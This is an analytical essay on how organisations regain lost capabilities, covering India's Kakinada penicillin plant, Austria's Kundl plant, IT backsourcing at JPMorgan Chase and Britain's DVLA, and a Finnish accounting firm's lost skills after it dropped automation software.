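Production of the common antibiotic amoxicillin starts with a mold. Workers grow it for about a week in large steel tanks, feeding it sugar, then filter the broth and extract penicillin G with a solvent. An enzyme cuts a side chain off the penicillin G, leaving a core called 6-APA. Attaching a different side chain to the core produces amoxicillin. Each kilogram of 6-APA takes about two kilograms of penicillin G.

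Fermentation is the hardest step to set up. It needs huge tanks, a lot of power and sterile conditions, since a stray microbe can ruin a whole batch. It also leaves spent mold and wastewater with traces of antibiotic. Making the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) involves no living organism. Manufacturers make an intermediate called para-aminophenol from petrochemicals and react it with acetic anhydride.

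American companies first mass-produced penicillin in the 1940s. The last American penicillin fermentation plant, which Bristol-Myers Squibb ran in Syracuse, New York, stopped production in the mid-2000s. Several Indian companies made penicillin G in the 1990s, but nearly all stopped during the following decade. Chinese producers had built much larger plants, with cheap power, help from local governments and lighter environmental enforcement, and sold at prices the others could not match. India kept the later steps of production and became a leading exporter of finished antibiotics made from Chinese materials. In the year to March 2024, China supplied 77% of India's imports of penicillin G and 94% of its 6-APA imports, according to India Seatrade News (2026).

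The American and Indian producers stopped making penicillin because of price. They still knew how to make it when they closed, and that knowledge faded afterward.

### A new plant at Kakinada

In 2020 the Indian government launched a subsidy scheme that pays companies for each tonne they make of certain drug ingredients. Aurobindo Pharma, one of India's largest drugmakers, joined through a subsidiary, Lyfius Pharma, which chose a site near Kakinada on the east coast. The project received environmental clearance in July 2021, according to the *Report of the Joint Committee* written for the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court. The plans covered 230 acres and included a power station and facilities for making penicillin G, glucose, 6-APA and amoxicillin. Aurobindo expected penicillin prices to fall, according to The Pharma Letter's *Aurobindo takes on China in Penicillin G market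 with its integrated plant* (2024), and wanted every step on one site to keep costs down. It planned to use 60% of the output itself.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated the plant in October 2024. It cost ₹2,500 crore (about $300 million) and can make 15,000 tonnes of penicillin G a year, according to The Week's *Lyfius Pharma Penicillin-G plant inaugurated by PM Modi* (2024).

Six months later, on 27 April 2025, a fire damaged some of the equipment. In Aurobindo Pharma's *Q4 FY25 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), managers put the damage at about ₹4 crore, less than $500,000. But the company also needed the state pollution board to renew its operating permit, and the plant stood idle for about nine weeks. Pharma Industrial India's *Aurobindo's Lyfius Pharma Resumes Penicillin-G Production at Kakinada Plant* reported that the permit came on 29 June.

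Aurobindo Pharma (2025) told investors that the Kakinada plant made around 1,050 tonnes from July to September. By January 2026 the plant was running at a rate of 9,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year. It took a little over three years to go from environmental clearance to inauguration, and four years to reach steady production.

### When prices fell

Import prices began falling around the time the plant was starting up. According to Aurobindo Pharma's *Q3 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), by February 2026 the company was breaking even on penicillin G but losing money on 6-APA, which its finance chief, S. Subramanian, said competitors were selling well below the cost of manufacture. Using its own penicillin did not protect Aurobindo from the low prices, because its amoxicillin factories could have used cheap imported 6-APA instead.

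The two businesses together lost more than ₹200 crore (about $23 million) in the year to March 2026, according to Aurobindo Pharma's *Q4 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). They turned positive in the last quarter, which Subramanian attributed mainly to higher volume but also to better yields. The quarterly figures suggest the plant made roughly 5,000 tonnes of penicillin G that year. If so, the loss was about ₹400 per kilogram, nearly a fifth of the minimum import price the government later set.

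This is a rough estimate of the cost gap, and probably too low, because the loss excludes interest and the cost of the plant. Spread over ten years at 10,000 tonnes a year, the ₹2,500 crore investment adds ₹250 to each kilogram. The subsidy is ₹240 crore for every 10,000 tonnes, or ₹240 per kilogram. It would pay for nearly the whole plant if it lasted ten years, but the scheme ends well before that.

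On 29 January 2026 the government also set minimum import prices for one year. Officials said they were countering the dumping of cheap materials, particularly from China, according to Medical Dialogues' *Centre Sets Minimum Import Price for Key Antibiotic APIs*. Importers need special permission to bring in penicillin G for less than ₹2,216 per kilogram (about $25), 6-APA for less than ₹3,405 or amoxicillin for less than ₹2,733. World Trade Scanner's *Minimum Import Price (MIP) Introduced for Penicillin, Amoxicillin and 6-APA* notes an exemption for materials that go into exports, so Indian factories can still buy Chinese penicillin below the minimum price for products they sell abroad.

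The government had to set minimum import prices for three products because protecting only one shifts the cheap imports to the next product in the chain. The three minimums are still inconsistent. An Indian company that pays the minimum price for penicillin G spends ₹4,432 on the two kilograms needed to make one kilogram of 6-APA, while a competitor can import a kilogram of 6-APA for ₹3,405. An analyst raised this mismatch on the February call, and Subramanian agreed with the arithmetic. Aurobindo avoids some of the problem by converting its penicillin while it is still liquid, which saves the cost of crystallizing it. A company that made only 6-APA could not do this.

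The floors are due to expire in January 2027. In September 2026 India opened anti-dumping investigations into all three products after Aurobindo's subsidiaries applied for them, and these could lead to longer-lasting duties. Lyfius alleged that Chinese imports were materially delaying the start of domestic production, according to Open Magazine's *India Launches Anti-Dumping Probes Into Seven Chinese Products, Including Key Drug Ingredients*. Four months earlier, Aurobindo had told investors that the business was making money. Companies have reason to emphasize their strength when talking to investors and their difficulties when seeking trade protection, but the two accounts could both be true, since the profit came after the floors took effect. In October Modi publicly celebrated the return of penicillin G production to India, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Lokesh Thanks Modi for Resumption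 of Penicillin G Production in Kakinada* (2026).

Patients would hardly notice the price difference that threatens these plants. A week's course of amoxicillin, 21 capsules of 500 milligrams each, contains about 12 grams of the ingredient, which costs about 36 cents at the Indian floor price. If the ingredient cost 50% more, the course would cost 18 cents more. But the company that buys the ingredient competes with other makers of the same capsules, usually on price alone. It cannot charge its customers more for a safer supply, so it has little reason to pay for one.

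### The plant that never closed

A plant in Kundl, a small town in the Austrian Alps, has made penicillin since the 1940s. Sandoz, which was the generic-drug division of Novartis until 2023, runs it. fDi Intelligence quoted Peter Stenico, the head of Sandoz in Austria, as saying of large European plants that cover every step of penicillin production, "We are basically the only remaining one."

In July 2020 Sandoz and the Austrian government announced a joint investment of more than €150 million in the plant (Novartis, *Sandoz announces plans for joint investment*, 2020). Austria paid a third because it wanted to secure the supply of essential antibiotics after the pandemic had exposed the risk of disruption (Willams, *Austria Invests in Novartis' Antibiotics Plant*, 2020). The public money was mainly for new process technology, and in return Sandoz would keep making penicillin ingredients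 in Europe for ten years (European Pharmaceutical Review).

| | Kundl, Austria | Kakinada, India |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project | Continuous production since the 1940s | No plant |
| Investment | €150 million (about $165 million) | ₹2,500 crore (about $300 million) |
| Government help | €50 million toward the investment | ₹240 per kilogram produced, and minimum import prices |
| Announcement or clearance | July 2020 | July 2021 |
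| Opening | November 2023 | October 2024 |
| Steady production | Never stopped | From July 2025 |

Both projects took about 40 months to open, so Kundl's experience did not make construction faster. But Sandoz already had trained staff and established customers, could keep selling penicillin throughout, and needed about half as much money. The comparison is loose because Sandoz upgraded part of a site, while Lyfius built a whole one. Sandoz also reports Kundl's output in packages rather than tonnes, which rules out comparing the subsidies per kilogram. After a further €50 million expansion of the packaging and tablet stage, the site could make 240 million packages a year, more than double its 2021 output, according to Outsourced Pharma's *Sandoz Opens New Antibiotic Production Facility In Austria* (2024).

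Kundl is the strongest evidence that price matters more than knowledge. Its staff had about 75 years of unbroken experience, yet its owner still sought public money to modernize. Novartis said in *Sandoz announces plans to further strengthen its antibiotics manufacturing setup in Europe* (2021) that it was modernizing partly to remain "cost-competitive on the global market". Sandoz might have paid for the work itself, since any company has reason to accept a subsidy. But Austria was still able to buy ten years of production for €5 million a year without anyone having to relearn the work.

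Kundl is also exposed to other countries' attempts to bring production home. The Indian investigation into 6-APA covers imports from the European Union as well as China, so India may end up protecting a subsidized domestic plant from competition with the subsidized plant in Austria.

### Paracetamol in France

France lost its paracetamol production in 2008, when the chemical company Rhodia closed its plant at Roussillon, south of Lyon. In June 2020 President Emmanuel Macron promised that France would be able to make the drug again within three years. Seqens, a French maker of drug ingredients, agreed to build a new plant at Roussillon with a capacity of about 15,000 tonnes a year. The plant would cost around €100 million, and the state would pay a substantial share. Sanofi and Upsa, two large sellers of paracetamol in France, agreed to buy from it.

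Knowledge does not seem to have been the main obstacle to this project, since the chemistry is more than a century old and producers in several countries use it every day. Yet by 2025 Seqens was planning to start production in 2026, three years later than Macron had promised. The job was harder than repeating the old process partly because Seqens chose a new method, meant to pollute less and need fewer workers. A copy of the 2008 plant would have had the costs that closed it. Financial trouble added to the difficulty, and the company's owners had to refinance it in 2024.

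The French government dealt with the price problem by finding customers before construction began, which is probably the project's most useful feature. A purchase contract assures the plant of sales even when Asian prices fall, whereas Aurobindo had to wait until 15 months after its plant's inauguration for a minimum import price.

### An American plant that imports its ingredient

The United States still has a factory in Bristol, Tennessee, that turns amoxicillin powder into capsules and tablets. The British company GSK sold it in 2011, and it passed through two more owners, the second of which collapsed financially. Jackson Healthcare, an American staffing company, bought it in 2021 and formed a business called USAntibiotics to run it. The new owner could restart production without developing anything new because the equipment was in place and the products already had American approval.

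The Bristol plant's main difficulty was selling its product. USAntibiotics said the plant could supply most or all of the country's amoxicillin, but it ran far below capacity because buyers preferred cheaper imports. The company also bought the active ingredient abroad, so only the last step of production took place in the United States. A shortage of penicillin G would have stopped the plant just as it would have stopped a factory in India.

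Tariffs have so far done little to help this kind of plant. The 100% tariff on imported medicines that President Trump announced in September 2025 targeted branded and patented drugs and offered relief to companies building American plants. Amoxicillin and paracetamol are generics. Patented drugs have high margins, so their makers can more easily afford an American factory, but these are not the drugs whose production moved abroad because of price. A tariff on generic tablets would help the Bristol plant, while one that also covered their ingredients would raise its costs, because nobody in the United States ferments penicillin for it.

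### How much of the price is knowledge

Environmental rules and drug approvals have delayed these projects but not stopped them. The permit delayed the Kakinada project by nine weeks, and waste treatment is one reason its product is more expensive. Approval matters most to producers that sell to other companies, since a drugmaker usually has to test a new ingredient and notify regulators before changing suppliers. Aurobindo avoided much of this by using nearly all its early output itself. It made its first substantial outside sales, worth more than ₹100 crore, in early 2026.

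Part of the price gap may be due to a difference in know-how. Since the 1940s, breeders have improved the penicillin mold until it produces more than ten thousand times as much per liter as Alexander Fleming's original. Companies keep their best strains secret, along with the feeding schedules and temperatures that suit them. A plant with a worse strain can make good penicillin, but it gets less from each batch for the same tank time, power and labor. If the yield is 10% lower, the cost per kilogram is about 11% higher.

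Aurobindo's managers reported improving yields in November 2025 and again in February and May 2026, so the company was still learning more than a year after the inauguration, even though it had run a penicillin business in China in the 2000s. But it was already breaking even on penicillin G by February 2026, when importers were still selling off cheap stock and the new minimum prices had hardly begun to work. Evidently it could cover its running costs while it was still learning. Subramanian also said in February that the company was still bringing more fermenters into use and would increase output at a pace that avoided a market surplus, so demand as well as skill limited production.

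Aurobindo says Chinese companies sell 6-APA below cost, but it was asking for protection and has not published its yields. If the Chinese producers have better strains, some of what Aurobindo calls predatory pricing reflects lower production costs. The anti-dumping investigations may not settle the question, because India usually estimates a fair price for Chinese goods from costs elsewhere, not from the Chinese producers' own accounts.

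This evidence suggests that lost knowledge caused perhaps a year or two of poor yields in India and some part of a $23 million loss, while price has threatened all of these plants, including those whose operators had lost no knowledge. The estimate for lost knowledge applies to a large company that had previous experience of fermentation and its own amoxicillin factories to supply. Only one Indian company has brought penicillin G back at this scale, and a newcomer without those advantages would probably find it harder both to learn the process and to sell the product.

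## Companies that took work back from contractors

Aurobindo had to train its own people because its Chinese suppliers kept their staff. A company that ends a contract with a supplier closer to home can sometimes take on the supplier's staff along with the work. The best-documented cases are in computing, because many companies and governments handed whole IT departments to contractors from around 1990 and some later took them back.

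### JPMorgan Chase and IBM

In December 2002 JPMorgan Chase signed a seven-year, $5 billion contract for IBM to run its computer infrastructure, and about 4,000 of the bank's employees and contractors moved to IBM. The bank merged with Bank One in July 2004 and canceled the contract that September, after 21 months. It took back its data centers, help desks and networks in January 2005, about four months later, according to Datamation's *IBM loses JPMorgan outsourcing deal*.

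The bank told Baseline, a business technology magazine, that nearly all the staff came back too. Within about a year, the bank had completed 500 system conversions. One of these, which IBM had begun, moved 94 million credit card accounts onto a single system. IBM had mainly run machines and networks, so the bank had less need to recover code and documents than if IBM had written its software.

In CIO's *Backsourcing Pain*, several employees said that projects had slowed down and some day-to-day tasks had not been done. David Rosario, a network engineer, had to interview for his own job when it moved to IBM. Soon after he returned to the bank, his job was on a list of 12 to be cut, because Bank One already had people doing the same work. A spokesperson for the bank denied any struggle, saying that the staff had "simply changed employers, not jobs". Both accounts could be true, since systems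 can keep running while projects stall, but neither side gave figures for the disruption.

The bank had unusual advantages because Bank One brought more than $500 million of investment in data centers and managers who had already ended an outsourcing deal with IBM and AT&T. The merger therefore supplied much of the absorptive capacity that a company needs to take work back. IBM had apparently not performed badly. A Baseline column argued that the merger and the bank's own overspending had caused the contract to fail, noting that the bank spent about $28,300 per employee on technology while comparable banks spent $12,700.

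Austin Adams, the bank's technology chief, told eWeek that a company must be large enough to attract skilled staff and bargain with suppliers if it is to take work back, and that smaller companies were more likely to benefit from outsourcing. The bank saved the 15% to 20% margin it had paid on equipment and software bought through IBM, but Adams said it was too early to give a figure for the total savings.

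### Britain's driver licensing agency

The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), which keeps the records of Britain's drivers and vehicles, took its IT work back in 2015 after 22 years without its own IT operation. Its last contract, with IBM, Fujitsu and Concentrix, had run for 13 years and cost £1.6 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *DVLA brings IT back in-house after decades of outsourcing*. Even small changes to a system could take weeks of contract work. *It's all about people* (2015), a post by the Government Digital Service, which helped with the exit, describes the agency's remaining technology staff as "an assurance team" that checked whether the contractors delivered what the contract specified. The agency still had more capability than the Ministry of Defence had when it tried to follow the Astute submarine program.

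The agency decided to take the work back in November 2013. It first hired its own systems architects, who plan how computer systems fit together, and they spent two years designing the agency's exit from its contracts. Iain Patterson, a technology chief on loan from the digital service, worked out what the main contract contained. By the end, the agency had completed or re-let more than 180 contracts with other suppliers, according to DVLA (2016).

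The switch took place on 11 September 2015. British law lets employees follow their work to a new employer or decline to, so the agency did not know until that morning how many would come. It had put together a small emergency team in case key people did not transfer. 302 people transferred, and Foster (2015) reported in the magazine Civil Service World that many had already been working on one floor of the agency's own building. The agency had taken on more than 400 roles, according to UKAuthority, so it had to fill about a quarter of them in other ways. It also paid a consultancy about £246,000 to help manage the transition (Contracts Finder, 2015).

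Services to the public kept running. In that financial year the main online licensing services were available for 99.97% of their scheduled hours, against a target of 98%. DVLA's *Taking control of our future* (2015) forecast savings of around £70 million from not holding a new competition for the contract, and then £22.5 million a year.

Changing the systems was much harder than running them. The agency had taken back Drivers90, a 25-year-old mainframe system that still supported major services. Agency staff wrote in Transforming Together's *Transformation and innovation at the DVLA* (2018) that change was still slow and costly. One new system took so long to deliver that its supplier no longer supported it on the day it went live. DVLA's *Escaping from Legacy World* (2018) put the work left in the modernization program at more than 300,000 days of work, enough to occupy the agency's whole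 2015 IT workforce of about 630 people full-time for more than two years. The Department for Transport's *Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) review* (2024) found that new vehicle systems were still several years away, although vehicles account for most of the agency's transactions.

The agency regained the ability to run its systems in under two years because it hired the people who had been running them. Those people had spent years maintaining old systems, and probably few had much practice replacing them. But the agency's slow progress since then in replacing the systems is weak evidence of lost skill, because they might have been just as hard to replace if it had never outsourced anything.

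### What studies of backsourcing find

Researchers have studied why companies take IT work back more than how they do it or how well it goes. *Backsourcing of Software Development* (Molléri, Lassenius and Jørgensen, 2021) reviews 17 papers covering 26 cases, selected from 5,402 search results across seven databases. Only six of the cases involved software development. Companies most often took work back to improve quality, lower costs or gain more control. The review identified 14 positive outcomes and nine negative ones, but these counts are not a success rate, because a single company can report several of each.

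Ejodame and Oshri, in *Understanding knowledge re-integration in backsourcing*, explain why taking work back can be harder than handing it over. A company that outsources a task teaches it to a supplier that regularly takes on such work and has well-practiced methods for learning it. When the work returns, the company has to relearn it, which it may do only once, and its own experts have often moved to the supplier or retrained for other jobs. Its managers have been managing a supplier, which does little to build the company's ability to learn the work itself.

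Work should be harder to take back when it is more specialized and more closely tied to the company's other work. Research and development should therefore be harder to take back than a call center. Ejodame and Oshri studied seven cases at five companies and found that, besides formal handovers, the companies had to coordinate closely with the supplier's experts and make sense of what they were being taught. The evidence is thin, since the study included only 14 interviews, all with people on the client's side and nine of them at one logistics company.

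JPMorgan Chase and the DVLA avoided much of this problem by taking on the people who already knew the work. Manufacturers that bring work back from another country usually can't do that.

### An e-bike maker that learned in stages

FIVE, a small Italian company, designed and sold electric bikes that a Chinese company made for it. It had never built one itself, so it was gaining the capability for the first time rather than regaining it. The case is still useful evidence because *Implementing reshoring* (Barbieri, Dosi and Vignoli, 2023) follows the company from 2015 to 2022 and records what it learned and in what order.

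An air-conditioning company founded FIVE in 2007. By 2013 Chinese wages had risen, and faults in the bikes' paint and batteries were costing money and threatening the company's reputation. In 2014 FIVE began assembling bikes itself on a small pilot line in its parent company's building. It hired a few workers, one of whom had assembled ordinary bicycles, and they tried out different sequences of steps and wrote assembly sheets. At first they used mostly the same parts as the Chinese factory. That factory kept making finished bikes for FIVE in the meantime, so mistakes on the pilot line did not leave customers without bikes.

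FIVE opened a larger plant in May 2017 and stopped buying finished bikes within a few months, about three years after it started. It also took over painting. In 2018 it added a battery line. A Taiwanese company installed the line and spent several weeks teaching FIVE's staff to use it. The battery made up about a third of a bike's cost, and assembling it in-house let FIVE test the cells and the finished unit. Once its staff understood the battery, FIVE worked with a local electronics company to design a better control system for it.

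FIVE still buys frames from Asia, where a supplier sells them at prices that the few European makers can't match. It also tried to develop its own motor but gave up because of the cost, the technical difficulty and the fast-changing market. It later turned to a local company to develop one.

Barbieri and colleagues conclude that learning drove the process, since each stage gave FIVE the knowledge to choose the next. Revenue grew from just under €1 million in 2015 to more than €5 million in 2020, but the European e-bike market was also growing fast. The study does not compare FIVE's costs in Italy with what it had paid in China, and most of the evidence comes from FIVE's own managers. Barbieri and colleagues also cite case studies in which companies that had produced abroad for longer had lost more of the necessary knowledge.

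### Otis and Boeing

The elevator maker Otis moved much faster than FIVE and had more trouble. In 2012 it shifted production for the North American market from Nogales, Mexico, to a new factory in Florence, South Carolina. Otis owned the Mexican plant, so this was reshoring without backsourcing. The company already knew how to make elevators, but most of the people who made them stayed in Mexico. Deliveries fell behind, and Otis lost about $60 million in sales. Press accounts blamed a shortage of experienced workers in Florence and the number of things Otis changed at once, including its supply chain software and the location of its engineers.

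The loss was only about half a percent of Otis's yearly revenue of around $12 billion, and the factory stayed open. A company the size of FIVE could not have survived such a loss. FIVE limited its risk by keeping its old source of supply until the new plant worked. Timing seems to have mattered similarly when Lockheed moved production of its P-3 aircraft.

Boeing bought its supplier, the opposite of FIVE's approach. In 2005 it had sold its factories in Wichita, Kansas, and in Oklahoma to the Canadian investment company Onex for about $900 million in cash, and most of the workforce went with them. The new company, Spirit AeroSystems, continued making the fuselage of Boeing's 737. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 in flight. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had removed the panel so that Spirit's staff could repair faulty rivets beside it, and that nobody had put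 back the four bolts that held it in place. Buying Spirit addressed only part of the problem, because the rivet defect began at Spirit but the failure to replace the bolts happened at Boeing.

Boeing agreed to buy Spirit that July and completed the purchase in December 2025. It paid $4.7 billion in shares and took on debt, for a total of $8.3 billion. This is not directly comparable with the earlier sale price, because Spirit had grown and added other sites in the meantime. Spirit also made parts for Airbus, Boeing's main competitor. Airbus took over the factories that made them and received $439 million because those factories were losing money. The sale would have been very difficult without Airbus's agreement.

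About 15,000 Spirit employees joined Boeing, which regained a working capability in one step but also took on Spirit's faults and losses. It will be hard to tell whether the purchase caused any later improvement, because Boeing had already started checking fuselages in Wichita before accepting them.

| Case | Who did the work before | Did the staff come with it? | Trouble reported |
|---|---|---|---|
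| JPMorgan Chase | IBM, for 21 months | Yes, nearly all of 4,000 | Slower projects, according to staff; the bank denied it |
| DVLA | Contractors, for 22 years | Mostly: 302 people for more than 400 roles | None at the switch; slow replacement of old systems |
| FIVE | Chinese manufacturer | No | Gave up its own motor |
| Otis | Its own plant in Mexico | Mostly not | Late deliveries and about $60 million in lost sales |
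| Boeing | Spirit, for 20 years | Yes, about 15,000 | Inherited Spirit's losses and quality problems |

The companies that took over their contractors' staff got the work back with little interruption, even after 20 years or more. Five cases can only suggest a pattern, and moving a factory between countries is harder than changing who employs a computer operator. But the pattern fits the evidence from Lockheed, where experience seems to have left with the workers.

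### Consultants and the ability to judge

Governments also delegate intangible work, such as analysis, planning and advice. In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington of University College London argue that heavy use of consultants weakens governments because officials who hire consultants for difficult work do not learn to do it themselves. The officials then become worse at judging the advice they buy, so they need to buy more. In the terms used here, the government loses its oversight expertise as well as its capability.

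In 2020 Theodore Agnew, a British minister, wrote that relying on consultants "infantilises the civil service" because it deprives able staff of the most challenging work. Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues studied 120 English hospital trusts over four years and found that those that spent more on consultants became less efficient on average. However, hospitals in trouble are more likely to call in consultants, and it is hard to rule this out completely as an explanation. Efficiency is also only an indirect measure of whether managers can judge advice.

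The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave several months of free consulting to randomly chosen plants at private Indian textile companies. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. More than eight years later, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still better managed than plants that had received less help. The consultants were there to teach, and the plants' own managers had to run the new systems afterward, which gave those managers much more practice than a ministry gets when it pays a consultancy to write its strategy.

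The DVLA's case supports parts of both arguments. Outsourcing had left its technology staff only checking contracts, as Mazzucato and Collington would predict. But a few architects and a technology chief on loan restored enough judgment to plan the exit within two years, and the agency used a consultancy for part of the transition. The damage was reversible partly because the digital service had kept skilled people elsewhere in government. A country that relied on consultants in every department would not have such people to lend to an agency trying to rebuild its skills.

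### The companies that never tried

All these cases involve organizations that tried to take work back and survived long enough for somebody to write about them. A company that wanted its work back but judged it hopeless simply renews the contract, leaving no record of a failed attempt. *East, west, would home really be best?* (Oshri, Sidhu and Kotlarsky, 2019) starts from the puzzle that many companies are unhappy with offshore outsourcing, yet relatively few bring the work back in-house.

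A Deloitte study that Ejodame and Oshri cite found that about 70% of clients had some bad experience with outsourcing, and a quarter of those took work back. Out of 100 clients, 70 would be unhappy, and about 18 of those would have tried to take work back. If 16 of the 18 succeeded, their success rate would be nearly 90%. But the share of all unhappy companies able to take work back would be 23% if none of the other 52 could have done it, and 97% if all of them could have. The published cases can't narrow that range, because they include only companies that tried.

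The companies that tried to take work back probably had better prospects than those that did not. JPMorgan Chase had just acquired data centers and experienced managers, the DVLA's contractors worked in its own building, and Boeing could afford to buy its supplier. Some of the 52 may have stayed with their contractors for other reasons, such as a small problem that a new contract could fix, so their decision to stay does not show that they were unable to take the work back.

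Publicity distorts the record in the other direction. The press covered Otis because its move went wrong, and JPMorgan Chase because its contract had been the largest of its kind. Journalists and researchers don't notice a company that hires back three payroll clerks without trouble. Small, easy returns are therefore probably missing from the record along with the hopeless cases, and nobody has counted either group.

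## Companies that took work back from software and AI

Britain's driver licensing agency could take back its computer systems quickly because it hired the people who had been running them. A company that has handed work to software can't do that, so it has to rely on what its own staff remember or pay the software's maker for help. The best-documented case is a Finnish accounting firm that dropped a program in 2015 and then found that its accountants could no longer do the work the program had done.

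### Software for a tedious job

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, call the firm AccComp to protect its identity. It has almost 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. One of its units does other companies' accounting, so those clients had already handed over the work before AccComp passed part of it on to software.

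That part was fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value. In Finland the amount a company writes off in its accounts can differ from the amount it deducts for tax. If a company buys a machine for €100,000, writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts and deducts 25% of the remaining value each year for tax, then after two years it has written off €20,000 and deducted €43,750. The accountant has to record the €23,750 difference and keep it up to date. Some of AccComp's clients were energy companies with large, complex assets. Errors build up over the years and are hard to trace. Because the law gives little practical guidance, accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

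The program did nearly all of this. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, said that "you didn't have to think about anything at all." Accountants entered an asset's price and the method of writing it off, and the program calculated the rest and filled in a report identical to the tax office's form. Its maker updated it whenever tax law changed. It also drafted answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant copied these into her replies.

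According to the 2018 paper, the firm had used the program for more than a decade. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), which drew on further interviews with staff, dates its introduction to 2008, meaning the firm had used it for seven years. The seven-year figure is probably more reliable because it comes from a more detailed history of the firm. The unit had done much of the work by hand before 2008, so it once had the capability.

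### The step nobody knew about

In 2015 managers replaced the program and the firm's main accounting system with a new system, because they wanted everyone on one platform. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so accountants had to do the calculations in spreadsheets. The accountants had asked for certain features beforehand, but they could not list everything the old program did. One accountant, Amy, said they "kind of didn't even know" about its automatic steps.

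The planners had left out a function they called a "luxury feature", which allocated the differences between accounts and tax, like the €23,750 in the example. Nobody knew these allocations were needed, so nobody did them by hand, and balance sheets stopped matching.

Accounts differ on how long the allocations went undone. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it was two years, while an accountant they interviewed said the staff noticed after one. According to the 2023 paper, clients and the tax office began asking about mismatches some months after the switch. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker, who traced the missing differences and produced correct reports. One accountant thought the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

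The missing step resembles the impurity in Fogbank, except that the software's makers still knew exactly what their program did. AccComp could therefore buy the answer from them.

AccComp had also lost the person best placed to warn it, an accountant it had made the program's "key user", who took outside courses and passed on the material. This accountant disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterward. Carol, the head of the unit, was highly skilled in fixed-asset accounting, but she learned how little her staff knew only when she asked where a number came from and was told it came from the program's report. The firm therefore had some oversight expertise but had not used it, partly because nothing in the program's reports prompted anyone to look closely.

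### How the accountants relearned the work

The accountants first used an offline copy of the old program to look up how it had treated long-standing clients, and they compared its results with their own new calculations. They also copied its finished tax forms into spreadsheets and worked backward to find out how it had reached each figure. These methods were enough for the simpler cases.

The accountants studied the program's manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and met to solve problems together. They wrote their own manuals for different kinds of cases, which could later be used to train new staff. The firm ran workshops and sent accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, which were now compulsory. For the hardest cases, it kept paying the software's maker for advice.

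By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. That is slow, given that the same people had been responsible for the task throughout. Neither paper reports when, or whether, they got back to their old level. The work also took up much more of their time. One accountant who had previously done some fixed-asset work on the side now spent most of her day on it and disliked the change.

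Some of the staff also had to learn skills they had never had, rather than relearn old ones. Amy joined around the time the program arrived, and in 2018 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported that she had never had the manual skills. The 2023 paper describes her as having experience of standard cases but not of difficult ones, so she would still have had to learn part of the work for the first time. Had the firm kept the program for another ten years, more of the staff would have been like her and fewer like Sue, and the firm would have had to teach the work almost from scratch.

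The accountants pleaded with managers to add automatic fixed-asset functions to the new system. Managers at first refused because they thought the accountants should be able to do the work themselves, but the firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps. The accounting manager, John, was deeply frustrated at losing the program, yet he also called the episode a good "return to the roots". In Rinta-Kahila's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI*, he still considers the software highly beneficial and says his team was caught off guard because it had become complacent. Thin profit margins help explain his view, since a firm may not earn much from fixed-asset accounting done by hand.

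### A loop of reliance and complacency

The 2023 paper explains how the skill faded without anyone noticing. It uses system dynamics, a way of describing how causes and effects feed back on one another.

Accountants can make a tedious task easier by doing it attentively until practice makes them quick, which takes a long time, or by leaving it to software, which helps at once. If the software is almost always right, they become complacent and stop following what it does, keeping up with tax rules and checking reports before sending them out. Without practice their skill declines, so the task becomes harder to do by hand and they have even more reason to rely on the software.

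Managers went through a similar loop. The program freed time for other work, so the unit got more done with the same staff, and the managers saw no need to enforce training. They required only the key user to take outside courses. Amy recalled not paying attention in internal courses because the rules were already "thought out behind the software."

In this account, the program's reliability made the loss of skill worse, because the accountants had no reason to check software that almost never failed. They rarely opened the program's explanations of its calculations, but knowing the explanations were there made the program easier to trust. The loop also implies that an organization will not discover the loss from its results, because the results stay good for as long as the software runs.

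Skills did not have to decline. The program's makers had designed its explanations and offered training to keep users informed, and AccComp could have made both compulsory. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that managers should retain automation but focus on keeping people attentive while they use it.

### How much one firm can prove

The 2018 paper draws on 18 interviews with 16 people, only three of whom had used both the old program and the new system. The 2023 paper raises the number of interviews to 25 and relies on four people who had lost skill themselves. They mostly described events from years earlier, and nobody had tested their skills before, during or after they used the program. The accountants also wanted the program back, which gave them reason to stress how much they missed it.

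Some of the trouble may have had other causes. The firm changed its whole accounting system at once and lost its best-trained user, so even accountants who had kept up their skills might have made mistakes. The missing allocations are firmer evidence than the staff's memories, because clients and the tax office noticed the errors and the firm had to pay outsiders to correct them.

The feedback loop is less well supported. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues built it from this one case, so the case can't also test it. They showed the model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing, but this is evidence only that people in the trade recognize the problem. The program also followed fixed rules and, as Rinta-Kahila notes, did not use AI. Its rules made its results easier to work backward from than those of a system that learned its methods from data.

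### What Klarna reversed

Companies that replaced people with AI and then changed course have usually taken much less time to do so. The most cited example is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments. In February 2024 it said that a chatbot it had built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents (Hogg 2024). In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had led to "lower quality", and that it was recruiting people again.

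Klarna's reversal was small. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported that the company then had two new freelance agents, in a pilot where workers chose their own hours. Otherwise it was still not replacing employees who left, and a spokesperson said, "we're very much still AI-first." According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped the new arrangement would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna hired through contractors, so he was mainly proposing to replace one group of people with another.

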